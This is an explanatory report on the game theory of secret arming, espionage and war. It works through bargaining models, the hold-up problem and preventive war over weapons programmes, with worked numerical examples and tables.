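# Does espionage make war more or less likely when states arm in secret?

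## What links hidden arms, spying and war?

Espionage is the collection of information that another state tries to keep secret, and much of it concerns arms. States build weapons and fund strategic technology where their rivals cannot directly observe the spending. Rivals respond to this hidden investment with agents, reconnaissance aircraft, satellites and intrusions into computer networks. Scholars still disagree about whether espionage makes war more or less likely, as an essay on intelligence and war in the online magazine Engelsberg Ideas points out. Statesmen have been inconsistent too. Woodrow Wilson put open diplomacy first among the Fourteen Points for the settlement after the First World War, while governments were actively spying on each other.

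Much of the formal work on the question starts from the theory that war results from failed bargaining, which the political scientist James Fearon did most to establish. In an older view, states fight because they want something and expect victory to be worth the losses. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that the bargaining theory has displaced this view in widely used textbooks.

### War as a failed bargain

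*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that fighting harms both sides. Both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would produce. A desire for territory therefore cannot explain a war on its own, and an explanation must also show what stopped the two governments from reaching a deal.

Suppose, for example, that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each. In a war, A would win with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. These values add up to 0.8 because war destroys 0.2. Any split that gives A more than 0.5 and less than 0.7 therefore leaves both states better off than fighting. This interval is the bargaining range. In general, it runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B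 are the two sides' costs of war.

The width of the range depends on the costs, not on who is stronger. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would shift to between 0.7 and 0.9. A would get a better deal, but a deal would still be possible. The argument assumes that the states can divide the prize and that they do not enjoy gambling over it. Fearon thought both assumptions mild, since governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues to even out the split. Lake and Wan allow that religious or nationalist attachment to a piece of land may sometimes make it indivisible in practice.

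### Private information

A bargaining range helps the two states only if they can find it. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, while B believes its own chance is 0.7. A will not accept less than 0.5 and B will not accept less than 0.6, so no split satisfies both. With these costs, this happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1.2. Fearon argued that fully rational governments with the same evidence should arrive at the same estimate. If they disagree, at least one must have private information, meaning it knows something about its own strength or costs that the other does not.

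Hidden arms can lead to war by leaving a state unsure of its rival's strength. Suppose B may have secretly built a weapon that would cut A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3. War is worth 0.6 to B if it has the weapon and 0.3 if it doesn't. A must make a final demand without knowing whether B is armed. It can safely ask for 0.4, which B will accept either way, or it can ask for 0.7. An unarmed B will accept the larger demand, but an armed B will fight, leaving A with 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If A thinks the weapon exists with probability q, the larger demand is worth 0.7 − 0.5q on average, which is more than 0.4 as long as q is below 0.6. So if A puts the probability at one in three, and is right, it will make the larger demand and get a war one time in three. This is a sensible gamble given what A knows, but A wouldn't need to take it if it could see B's arsenal.

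If B simply tells A that it has armed, A has no reason to believe it, because an unarmed B would like to make the same claim. Fearon's example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted such warnings because they expected Russia to talk tough whatever it meant to do. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

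An armed B could offer proof, but doing so may hurt it in another way. Lindsey (2018) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that both strong and weak states may hide the truth about themselves because an uninformed enemy may choose the wrong strategy and fight worse. A state keeps quiet if this military advantage is larger than what it would gain in negotiations by disclosing the truth. Fearon describes a similar problem before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan knew far more than Russia did about how good the reformed Japanese army was, but it could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

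One reason for caution about this mechanism is that the risk of war depends on what states are uncertain about. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) uses mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, to prove results about every possible bargaining procedure. If states agree on the odds of victory and are unsure only about each other's costs, some procedure always avoids war, so Fey and Ramsay consider the usual reading of Fearon's result on costs overstated. If states are unsure about the value of war in general, no procedure can rule war out while either side remains free to attack. If they are unsure only about relative power, the uncertainty that hidden arms create most directly, whether a procedure can rule war out depends on the total cost of war and on whether an outsider is willing to subsidize a settlement.

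More private information does not always make war more likely, either. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can pay to learn its own strength in secret, for instance through a weapons test, before its rival makes it an offer. In the model, war is most likely when this learning is moderately expensive, because the rival then cannot tell whether the state has learned anything. The rival may make a low offer that a state aware of its weakness would accept, but an uninformed state rejects it and fights.

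Fearon had a doubt of his own, which seems to me-too-rarely quoted in proportion to its weight.

If secret capabilities often decided wars, leaders in a crisis should take an adversary's firmness as a sign of hidden strength and become less confident of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way, although they often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight. The mechanism is coherent, but it is much less certain how many wars it has started.

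### The commitment problem

Bargaining can fail even when neither side has secrets. In a commitment problem, a deal collapses because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it after becoming stronger.

Suppose A and B divide the territory afresh every year, and each values next year's share at 0.9 of this year's. Holding all of it for ever is then worth 10. A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 this year and will be 0.8 from next year on. Fighting would reduce B's payoff by 1, a tenth of the total, as before. If B fights now, it expects 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. If it waits, A will demand 0.9 of the territory every year from next year on, the most that B would concede rather than fight at the new odds. B's remaining 0.1 a year is worth 0.9 today. Even if A hands over the whole territory for this year, B's total is only 1.9, so B attacks.

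A would be willing to promise to keep its later demands modest, but nothing would hold it to the promise. Fearon's general condition is that B attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later and δ is the weight on next year (0.9 here). This is preventive war, in which a state fights to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept.

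A large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. If A would win with probability 0.75 by attacking first, but only 0.5 if B attacked first, A will attack unless it gets at least 0.65 of the territory, and B will attack if A gets more than 0.6. Both would still prefer some splits to war, but no split would stop both from attacking. Fearon doubted that this happens often, and thought that first-strike advantages mostly do harm by narrowing the range of splits that both sides would keep to.

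*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no private information and then invest in military capacity in secret before they bargain. Each state finds it worthwhile to keep the other unsure of its strength, in effect by arming partly at random, even though this creates a risk of war. States can therefore produce the uncertainty themselves, which fits with how much they spend on secrecy.

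Fearon noted that a rising state may want to give up or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. Secrecy undermines this kind of commitment, because it only works if the rival can tell that the state has followed through. A state that has abandoned a weapons programme is in no less danger than one that has continued, as long as outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

### Watching, theft and access

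Spies do several different things, and these affect the bargain in different ways.

Watching, such as photographing a missile field from a satellite, reveals how capable a rival is without giving the spy that capability. It improves A's estimate of the odds but does not change the odds themselves, at least until A acts on what it has learned.

Theft gives the spy the capability itself, such as a weapon design or the weights of an AI model (the learned numbers that let whoever copies them run the model). Theft does change the odds. It may also create new private information, because the victim may not know that it has lost its lead.

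Access, such as an agent inside a shipyard or malicious code inside a command network, could later be used for sabotage. It may be worth most to a state that uses it before the target finds it, and to that extent it resembles a first-strike advantage. The categories overlap in practice, particularly in computer networks. According to the essay in Engelsberg Ideas, the tools for copying data out of a network are also needed to attack it, so a defender who discovers an intrusion may be unable to tell what it was for.

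### What "stabilizing" can mean

Someone who calls spying stabilizing may mean that it leads to fewer wars, less arming, or fewer accidents in a technology race. A change that improves one of these outcomes can worsen another.

Less arming does not guarantee fewer wars. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) finds that weapons always deter when both sides have complete information. But when the two sides assess their situation differently and fear becomes a motive for fighting, more weapons can help or harm peace, depending on the amount.

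The example of B's secret weapon shows a conflict in the other direction, because better information prevents war but rewards arming. If A can see everything, there is no war, but an unarmed B gets only 0.3 while an armed B gets 0.6, so B has a good reason to arm if the weapon costs less than the difference. If A cannot see whether B is armed, but thinks it likely enough to play safe, B gets 0.6 without building anything.

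Spying can affect the risk of accidents differently from the risk of war. In a race to develop a new technology, such as advanced AI, a developer that fears losing may cut back on testing. If it learns that its rival is far behind, it could slow down and take more care. But the same news might encourage its government to press a temporary advantage, which would make war more likely.

### Two opposed answers

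The bargaining theory implies that spying can promote peace. If states fight because they misjudge each other's strength, accurate intelligence helps them reach a settlement, and if they fear that a rival will cheat on a deal, spies can check. Good intelligence may also show that a rival's preparations are defensive. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) argue that reconnaissance satellites changed what states can do with the information they gain from spying. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they explain that satellites make surprise attacks harder to prepare, which makes it harder for most countries to invade others successfully.

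Spying can also make war more likely by showing a state where and when to strike. An information advantage may not last, so a government that has one is tempted to use it quickly. Engelsberg Ideas partly attributes Israel's decision to launch the Six-Day War in 1967 to its excellent intelligence on Arab armies. Before 1904, Japan's intelligence service likewise gave its military a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, which Japan used to build an effective offensive plan. A government that catches foreign agents on its soil may also conclude that they are preparing an attack, and start preparing for war itself.

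## Does spying on secretly built arms make war less likely?

Better spying by A can change how much B arms as well as how much A knows, because B chooses what to build with some idea of how well A can spy and how A would respond. If A would go to war because it cannot see B's arsenal, a spy who reveals the arsenal should prevent the war, but this assumes that the spying doesn't change what B builds.

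### Why states keep each other guessing

In Meirowitz and Sartori's model, each state keeps its rival uncertain about its arms because being predictable would put it at a disadvantage. If both states armed and were sure of settling peacefully, either would do better to secretly skip the weapons and spend the money on something else. The rival cannot see the weapons, so the settlement would be the same without them, and nobody would use them without a war. But if each were sure that the other had no weapons, a state could arm in secret, refuse the settlement and fight with an advantage, which is tempting if weapons are cheap enough. Each state therefore adopts a mixed strategy, arming at random with fixed probabilities so that its rival cannot predict what it has.

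In *Investing in Failure*, Meirowitz and Ramsay summarize the theorem this way. War is possible in equilibrium if and only if the states randomize how much they arm. In equilibrium, neither state could do better by changing only its own plan. States can be certain of avoiding war only under a condition that Meirowitz and Ramsay call strong. Meirowitz and Sartori think this helps to explain why governments so often disagree about the balance of military power.

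Secret arms do little to deter attack. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, rule out any equilibrium in which states secretly arm but never fight. They quote Dr. Strangelove's complaint that a doomsday machine is pointless if it is kept secret.

Meirowitz and colleagues give two interpretations of random arming in the theory that do not require governments to decide by chance. Each government may have small reasons for or against arming that its rival cannot observe, so its choice looks random from outside. Or a government may fund weapons research that succeeds only some of the time, so its spending gives it only a chance of getting a weapon.

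The risk of war depends on how often states choose to arm. In an example from Meirowitz and Ramsay, an outside body can propose only an equal split, which only unarmed states accept. If an analyst assumes that each state is armed with probability 1/2, the risk of war is 3/4, and small changes in the cost or results of fighting do not affect it. They can affect it if states choose whether to arm, as can the price of weapons. Suppose that war is worth 0.7 to an armed state facing an unarmed one, 0.2 to the unarmed state, and 0.25 to each if both are armed. If a weapon costs 0.10, each state arms with probability 2/3 and the risk of war is 8/9. If it costs 0.15, each arms with probability 1/3 and the risk falls to 5/9.

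None of these models includes espionage. In 2019 Meirowitz and colleagues described it as an open question whether espionage or military inspections would lead to more or less arming, deterrence or conflict.

### A hidden weapon with a price

A small model extends the earlier example, in which B may have a secret weapon, by letting B decide whether to build it. The model is an illustration built for this report from standard parts, not a published result.

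The weapon raises B's war payoff by d = 0.3, from w = 0.3 to w + d = 0.6. Building it costs k = 0.1. A war destroys C = 0.2 in total. B first decides in secret whether to build the weapon. A then makes B one final offer of a share of the territory, and B either accepts it or fights.

As in the earlier example, only two offers make sense. The generous offer, 0.6, avoids war and leaves A with 0.4. The small offer, 0.3, leaves A with 0.7 if B is unarmed, but if B is armed it leads to war and A ends up with 0.2.

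Neither side can be predictable. If A were sure to offer 0.3, B would arm, since 0.6 − 0.1 is more than 0.3. But if B were sure to arm, A would offer 0.6, and B could then save the 0.1 by not arming and still get the same offer.

Let p be the probability that B arms. Compared with the generous offer, the small offer gives A d more if B is unarmed and C less if B is armed. A's expected payoff is the same from both offers when (1 − p)d = pC, which gives p = d/(d + C) = 0.6.

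Let g be the probability that A makes the generous offer. If B arms, it gets 0.6 from either the offer or war, so its payoff is w + d − k = 0.5. If B does not arm, its average payoff is w + gd. B is indifferent between arming and not arming when these payoffs are equal, which gives g = 1 − k/d = 2/3.

War happens when B is armed and A makes the small offer. The probability of this is p(1 − g) = k/(d + C), or 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, even though the two states began with no secrets.

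Both arms and war use up resources that the states could have shared. Here B spends 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 on arms on average, and war destroys 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total waste of 0.10.

### Adding a spy

Now suppose that A spies on B before making its offer, and learns with probability s whether B is armed. Otherwise A learns nothing and knows that its spying failed. B knows s but not whether A's spying succeeded.

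If the spying works, A learns whether B has armed and offers it 0.6 if it has and 0.3 if it hasn't, so there is no war. If the spying fails, A has to guess as before, and B still has to arm with probability 0.6 to keep A indifferent between the two offers.

But A must make the generous offer more often when its spying fails. An unarmed B now gets that offer only if the spying fails and A then chooses to be generous, so if A were no more generous than before, B would do better by always arming. B is again indifferent between arming and not arming when (1 − s)g = 1 − k/d, where g is the probability that A makes the generous offer after its spying fails. With s = 0.2, g must rise from 2/3 to 5/6.

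War now requires that B is armed, the spying fails, and A makes the small offer. The probability of this is p(1 − s)(1 − g), which simplifies to [d/(d + C)](k/d − s) and equals 0.08 at s = 0.2. If A had kept making the same offers when it saw no weapon, seeing the weapon one time in five would only have cut the risk from 0.20 to 0.16. The risk falls further because A now makes the small offer less often when it has seen nothing.

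At s = k/d, which is one third here, A is always generous when it cannot see whether B has armed, and the risk of war is zero. At higher values of s, A cannot be any more generous. A would discover an unarmed B too often, so B always arms and A always makes the generous offer.

| Detection probability s | B arms | Risk of war | Cost of arms | Cost of war | Total waste | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
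| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.060 | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.424 |
| 1/3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.440 |
| Above 1/3 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.400 |

B's payoff is 0.5 in every row. (At exactly one third, B is content with any probability of arming from 0.6 to 1, and the table shows the least wasteful case.)

Spying makes war less likely here, but it never makes B arm less, and very good spying makes B arm more. By the time A sees the weapon, B has already paid for it, so B still gains from having armed, as in the earlier example. The incentives would be different if A could destroy an unfinished programme, or if B could pay to hide the weapon from spies.

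A benefits from spying only when it finds B unarmed, because it can then offer 0.3 when it might have offered 0.6. Seeing a weapon lets A avoid a war, but A could have avoided that war without spying by offering 0.6, at no loss on average. Once B always arms, A gains nothing from spying, and if the spying costs money, A is worse off than with no spies.

Better information does not always lower the overall risk of war. Meirowitz and colleagues study peace talks in which two secretly armed states can send each other messages before bargaining. For given levels of arms, the talks prevent some wars. But they also make it less dangerous to enter a dispute with weapons, so more states arm, and the overall risk of war rises if arms are neither too cheap nor too expensive. A mediator does better by passing on only part of what each side confides, sometimes keeping a strong state from learning that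 its opponent is weak. This reduces both war and the reward for arming.

### Hidden investment in economics

Economists call a similar structure the hold-up problem. A manufacturer could invest in a better product that needs a part from one particular supplier. If the supplier sees the investment, it can raise its price and take the whole gain, so the manufacturer does not invest. Hiding the investment may help, because the supplier then has to guess how much the part is worth to the manufacturer.

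In an example from Krähmer (2024), *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments*, the part is worth 4 to the buyer, or 10 if the buyer has invested 3, and the seller names one price. The buyer invests with probability 0.4, because the seller then earns 4 on average whether it charges 4 or 10. The seller charges each price half the time. The buyer's expected gain from sometimes paying 4 for something worth 10 is 0.4 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.2, and its expected spending on the investment is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so investing in secret leaves it no better off than not investing. Krähmer credits the economist Faruk Gul with the general result that, with one offer and a constant cost of investing, both sides end up exactly as well off as they would have been if the seller could see everything.

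In the arms illustration, too, each state's payoff is the same under complete secrecy as when A sees everything, with A getting 0.4 and B getting 0.5. The total waste is also the same, but it comes partly from war under secrecy and entirely from arms when A sees everything. A government that compared only these extremes might conclude that spying merely replaces some wars with larger arsenals.

Waste is lower between the extremes, and economists have found this in other settings too. Lau (2008), in *Information and bargaining in the hold-up problem*, finds that with a single round of bargaining, the best arrangement leaves the seller partly informed. More information lets the seller take more of the gain, which discourages investment, but less information causes more deals to fall through. According to Krähmer's summary, better information benefits the seller in Lau's model but not the buyer.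 The same is true of A and B up to one third.

Meirowitz and Ramsay point out that the manufacturer's investment makes a deal more valuable, whereas arms change what each side gets if there is no deal. Economists usually worry that hold-up leads to too little investment, but any investment in arms is a waste for the two states taken together.

*Strategic Investments in Bargaining Positions with a Fixed Surplus* (Aköz, Anbarcı and Rong, 2017) comes closer to the arms case and mentions Iran and North Korea as examples. In its model, one player invests to improve what it would get without a deal, and the other then makes a final offer. If the second player sees everything, the first always invests and always gets an offer that matches its improved position. Total waste is lower if the second player sees only a very precise but imperfect signal. A player that starts out weak may then get an offer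 meant for a strong one, so it invests less.

### Spying on plans

The spy in the illustration looks for a weapon, whereas in *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) a player buys noisy information about how its opponent has decided to respond to future moves. One example is the chain-store game, in which a newcomer decides whether to enter a market and the established firm decides whether to start a price war. Once the newcomer has entered, a price war hurts both firms, so the newcomer would not normally believe a threat to start one.

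Espionage can make an established firm's threat of a price war believable. If the newcomer may find out that the firm has already committed itself to a price war, the firm has a reason to commit. In an earlier version of the paper, Solan and Yariv (1998) found that when spying is cheap enough, some established firms decide to fight and others to accommodate. The published version adds that spying takes place in such games only if the outcome would be different if the target committed first and openly. Similarly, good spying lets B arm first and be seen to have done so, which gives its secret weapons the effect of open ones.

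Solan and Yariv also find that in most games with two players and two choices each, the price of information affects whether the player buys it but not which information the player buys. Something similar happens in the illustration if A can pay 0.03 to see B's arsenal with certainty, and B cannot tell whether A has looked. A then looks one time in three, as it would at any price below 0.12. B arms nine times in ten, because A would stop paying to look if it almost never found B unarmed, and would look every time if it often did. There is no war, but B spends an average of 0.09 on arms and A spends an average of 0.01 on spying, so the total waste is back at 0.10.

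A's payoff is 0.4, the same as with no spies, and a lower price for spying would not raise it, because B would arm more often. A gains from spying only if it can commit to limiting how much it spies. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, goes further and argues that states will often fail to gather any information about their opponents, using the 2003 Iraq war as a case study. If Lindsey is right, the ability to spy does less to break the link between uncertainty and war than the table suggests.

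### What the spy can prove

The illustration assumes that A's spies are never wrong and can confirm the absence of a weapon as easily as its presence. Real intelligence services often find weapons without being able to prove that there are no others. The next table uses the same costs and payoffs but changes what the spies can do.

| What A's spying achieves | B arms | Risk of war | Total waste |
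|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the truth either way, one time in three | 0.60 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Finds an existing weapon one time in three, but never proves absence | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Confirms absence one time in three, but never finds a weapon | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Always produces a report, which is right four times in five | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

A spy who can only find weapons reduces the risk of war much less, from 0.20 to 0.15, and does not reduce the waste at all. When the spy finds nothing, A becomes a little more confident that B is unarmed and is tempted to make the small offer, although the spy may have missed a weapon. B can therefore arm more often before A would rather make the larger offer.

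Spying that can confirm the absence of arms works surprisingly well. A makes the small offer only when it knows that B is unarmed, so an armed B never has a reason to fight. Without confirmation, A suspects that B may be armed and makes the generous offer. An unarmed B still gets the generous offer two times in three, often enough that B is willing to stay unarmed half the time.

Nguyen and Tan (2019), in *Information control in the hold-up problem*, explain that buyers gain from investing when sellers don't know they have invested, while deals fail when sellers don't know that a buyer has not invested. It is therefore possible to prevent the failures and keep the incentive to invest. With arms, the pattern is reversed. Wars happen because A doesn't know that B is armed, while B's willingness to stay unarmed depends on A sometimes not knowing that it is unarmed. The best spying would ensure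 that A never concedes too little to an armed B, but would still let A concede more than necessary to an unarmed B fairly often.

Even uncommon false reports are a problem. In the last row of the table, suppose A made the small offer every time its spies reported no weapon. An unarmed B would then get the generous offer only one time in five, when the report was wrong, so B would always arm. In equilibrium, A has to ignore many reports that B is unarmed, and B arms so often that A loses nothing by ignoring them. Spying here reduces the risk of war by almost two thirds, but A's average payoff is no higher than it would be without spies.

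The outcome also depends on whether the spy sees the effort or the result. Suppose B's spending buys a chance of a working weapon, and A can see the budget but not whether the research succeeded. B would openly spend just enough for a 60 percent chance, at a cost of 0.06, and A would then pay 0.6 without waiting to find out whether the research had worked. There is again no war, but the whole gain goes to B, which nets 0.54. Hermalin and Katz (2009), in *Information and the hold-up problem*, likewise identify conditions in which being able to observe a buyer's investment leaves the seller worse off and the buyer better off.

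### Costs, repeated offers and spying on both sides

The jump in arming above s = 1/3 occurs because each increase in B's probability of having the weapon costs the same. Krähmer shows that a buyer gains from secret investment if each further increase in its chance of success costs more than the last, as it often does in research. Suppose B pays p²/12 for a probability p of having the weapon. Without spying, B still arms with probability 0.6 and the risk of war is still 0.2. Above s = 1/3, B's probability of arming now climbs gradually and reaches 1 only at about s = 0.56. Total waste is 0.07 under complete secrecy, 0.03 at s = 1/3, and 0.083 when A sees everything. An intermediate amount of spying is still best, but complete secrecy is now less wasteful than complete visibility.

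The single final offer is a stronger assumption. In *Unobservable investment and the hold-up problem* (2001), Gul shows that if the seller can make new offers in quick succession, the buyer invests efficiently even though the seller takes all the surplus. Lau finds that with repeated bargaining, it is best for the seller to know nothing. Spying on the buyer would then bring the two sides no joint benefit.

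This may not carry over well to a crisis between states. When a buyer refuses a price, both sides can wait for the next one. A state with a hidden weapon may attack in response to a low offer, and there may be no time for another. If A could reliably improve a rejected offer before any fighting started, it would need spies less to avoid war. But B would then have a reason to reject the first offer whether or not it was armed, and the hold-up results do not establish how much B would arm.

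The illustration also assumes that B knows exactly how strong it is. Gibilisco and colleagues drop this assumption and find that hard bargaining gives a state a reason to investigate its own strength, because more information is most likely to change its mind about an offer it is only just willing to accept. Such learning can either cause a war or prevent one, so they warn that when states choose how much to know, a correlation between uncertainty and war is hard to read as evidence for or against bargaining theories.

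Finally, only A spies and only B arms. If both states did both, each would have to consider what its rival had learned as well as what it had built. Chen (2017), in *Spying in Contests*, studies a related problem without bargaining. Two players compete for a prize, both lose whatever they spend, and each can first buy a noisy signal of how much the prize is worth to the other. Earlier work had found that players earn the same on average whether they know everything or nothing about each other's valuations. Chen finds that they earn more with partial knowledge, even after paying for the spying. A player can also gain from being spied on, because it can partly predict how its rival will use the information.

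Chen's players could get some of the same benefit without spies if both released partial information about themselves. But each does better by withholding its information, whatever the other does, so they never both disclose. This gives some support to two-sided spying as a substitute for openness that neither side would offer. That support is limited because players in Chen's contest cannot settle or choose whether to fight.

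## Does better detection prevent wars over suspected weapons programmes?

In the model of finished arms, A could discover B's weapon only once it was complete. But nuclear weapons take years to build. A rival that discovers the programme before the weapon is finished can bomb it or invade, and a government that expects such an attack may never start building.

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) base a theory of preventive war on this delay. Many earlier theories treated a shift in power as something that simply happens, as when one economy outgrows another. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, which summarises the article, describes large and rapid shifts of that kind as rare. Most large and rapid shifts result from a state choosing to invest in arms.

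### A threat that depends on detection

Suppose B is considering a programme that costs k and would be worth d to it once finished. With probability s, A discovers the programme in time and attacks, destroying it and causing B a further loss of L. B's expected gain from investing is (1 − s)d − sL − k, which is positive only if s is below (d − k)/(d + L). With the earlier values of d = 0.3 and k = 0.1, and with L = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. B therefore has no expected gain from starting a programme if A has at least a 40% chance of discovering it in time.

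The threshold falls as the punishment grows. If B's rulers expect an attack to drive them from power, L might be 1.7, and a 10% chance of discovery would be enough. The threshold rises if weapons are cheap. With L at 0.2 and a programme that costs almost nothing, it is 60%.

This reverses the earlier result. With d = 0.3, k = 0.1 and s = 0.5, B always arms if A responds to a finished weapon with a better offer, and never arms if A responds to an unfinished one with an attack that lowers B's payoff by 0.2. Detection can therefore encourage or deter arming, depending on how A responds to what it finds.

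The calculation makes several assumptions, which would matter just as much for a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. It assumes that B knows how likely A is to find the programme, that A's attack would work, and that A would carry it out, which makes sense only if the war would harm A less than B's weapon would. It also assumes that A's spies never report a programme that doesn't exist, and that A never attacks without evidence. The last assumption holds above the threshold, because A has no reason to attack a state that it expects to stay unarmed. Below the threshold, A expects B to be tempted to arm, and may prefer to attack even without evidence.

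### Striking without proof

In Debs and Monteiro's basic model, B first decides in secret whether to invest in a weapon. If B invests, A receives proof with probability s, and if B doesn't, A never sees any. A then either attacks or makes an offer. If B has invested and A does not attack, the weapon is ready in the next period.

B's war payoff is w₀ without the weapon and w₁ with it. A's war payoff before the weapon exists is a, and both states give the next period a weight of δ. The weapon is worth d = δ(w₁ − w₀) to B, and A loses the same amount if B gets it. A preventive war destroys C = 1 − w₀ − a. A bears all of this loss, because its offers never leave B better off than a war would. For the same reason, B loses only its investment if A attacks, so L is zero.

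If d ≤ k, the weapon is not worth its price and B doesn't build it. If d is above k but no higher than C, B arms and A tolerates it, because a war would hurt A more than the weapon would. With d = 0.3, k = 0.1 and C = 0.2, the weapon is worth building and also worth a war to prevent. There is still peace if (1 − s)d ≤ k, meaning the chance of finishing the weapon unnoticed is too small to justify its price. B stays unarmed, and A never sees the proof that would make it attack. When investment is fully transparent, s is 1, so this condition always holds and there is always peace.

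If s is too low, both sides must act unpredictably. If B never invested, A would trust its spies when they found nothing, and B could then build a weapon and present A with a fait accompli. If B always invested, A would always attack and B's investment would be wasted. In equilibrium, B invests with probability q = 1/[s + (1 − s)d/C]. When A has seen nothing, it makes a peaceful offer with probability r = k/[(1 − s)d] and otherwise attacks. A is willing to attack on suspicion alone only if it thinks the chance that B is arming is at least C/d, which is two thirds here.

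With these numbers, the formulas give the following results. A mistaken war is one against a B that has not invested.

| Detection probability s | B invests | A attacks when it has seen nothing | Risk of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 20% |
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 5% |
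| 2/3 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Better detection always helps in this model, but below the threshold it helps very little, mostly by reducing the share of mistaken wars. B invests more often as s rises, as it did when A's spies could find a finished weapon but never prove that there was none. When s reaches two thirds, both investment and war disappear. Real governments do not know s, d and k precisely, so they could hardly expect such a sharp change or know which side of the threshold they were on.

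### Why effective attacks hit more innocent states

In a longer version of the model, B can try to arm again after a war, but only after N periods. Debs and Monteiro call N the effectiveness of preventive war. When N is larger, A gains more from a war, so it is willing to attack on weaker suspicion. B knows this and invests in a secret programme less often. But A's probability of attacking when it has seen no sign of a programme stays the same, because it depends only on how tempting a programme is to B. A larger share of A's attacks therefore happen when B has not invested.

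The effect can be large. Suppose the weapon would cost 0.3 to build and raise B's yearly share by 0.1, and a war would destroy 0.2. Suppose also that each year counts 0.9 as much as the one before, and that A detects half of all programmes. If a war stops B from trying again for two years, B invests in 48 percent of the years in which it can, and 35 percent of A's attacks are mistaken. If a war stops B for nine years, B invests in only 9 percent of the years in which it can, and the yearly risk of war falls from 49 to 36 percent, but 83 percent of A's attacks are mistaken. An observer who later found that most of the targets were unarmed might conclude that A was reckless, although most of them were unarmed because of the threat of attack.

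A could instead encourage B to stay unarmed by offering it a larger share every year for as long as no programme is detected. But these concessions also make war more attractive to A, since a war would disarm B for several years without them. Debs and Monteiro show that such a deal can be impossible even when both states care a great deal about the future.

### Watching a programme advance

A state that discovers a weapons programme usually does not have to decide at once whether to attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state, A, that can wait and see how far a rival, B, gets with its programme. B has to master two stages, such as enriching uranium and then building a warhead. In each period that it tries, B masters the first stage with probability ε or, once past that stage, completes a weapon with probability λ. In each period,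 A has probability σ of learning which stage B has reached, and otherwise learns nothing.

Without an agreement to stop the programme, B always keeps going, and A waits until a weapon seems imminent. Let p and p_n be A's chances of winning a war before and after B has the weapon, and c_A and c_B the costs of war per period. If A knows that B has reached the second stage, it attacks when

[δλ/(1 − δ)] × (p − p_n − c_A − c_B) > 1 − p + c_A.

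The left side is the loss A risks by waiting, minus the costs of war. The right side is what A gives up now by fighting. This can be substantial, because if B expects to have nuclear weapons soon, it will accept very poor terms in the meantime.

A may also attack after a long enough silence. In Bas and Coe's formula for A's suspicion, a longer silence has two opposing effects. B has had more time to pass the first stage, which raises suspicion, but if B had passed it long ago, it would probably have a weapon by now, which lowers suspicion. With ε = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the probability that B is in the second stage is 28 percent after one silent period, 60 percent after three and 77 percent after five, and it keeps rising towards 100 percent. If λ is 0.5 instead, the probability never exceeds 43 percent, so A may never be suspicious enough to attack.

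Chance therefore plays a large part in how these contests end. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) presents an early version of the model and matches its possible paths to real cases. The Soviet Union finished its bomb in 1949, before the United States expected it. Israel attacked Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 after each had built a reactor that could supply plutonium. Iraq in the 1990s went through repeated crises in which the United States prepared for war until inspectors found that the suspected programmes were still rudimentary. A war begun after a long silence can be mistaken in this model too, but the mistake is about B's progress, since B is always trying to get the weapon. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the victim of a mistaken war has no programme at all.

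Better monitoring reduces mistaken wars here, but Bas and Coe find that it usually makes war more likely overall. This is clearest if A attacks only when it knows that B has reached the second stage. With λ = 0.1, increasing σ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts B's chance of getting the weapon from 53 to 18 percent and raises the risk of war from 47 to 82 percent. If A's monitoring is poor and it is quick to attack, better monitoring can make war less likely, because A more often discovers that B is still in the first stage and waits, which gives B more time to succeed.

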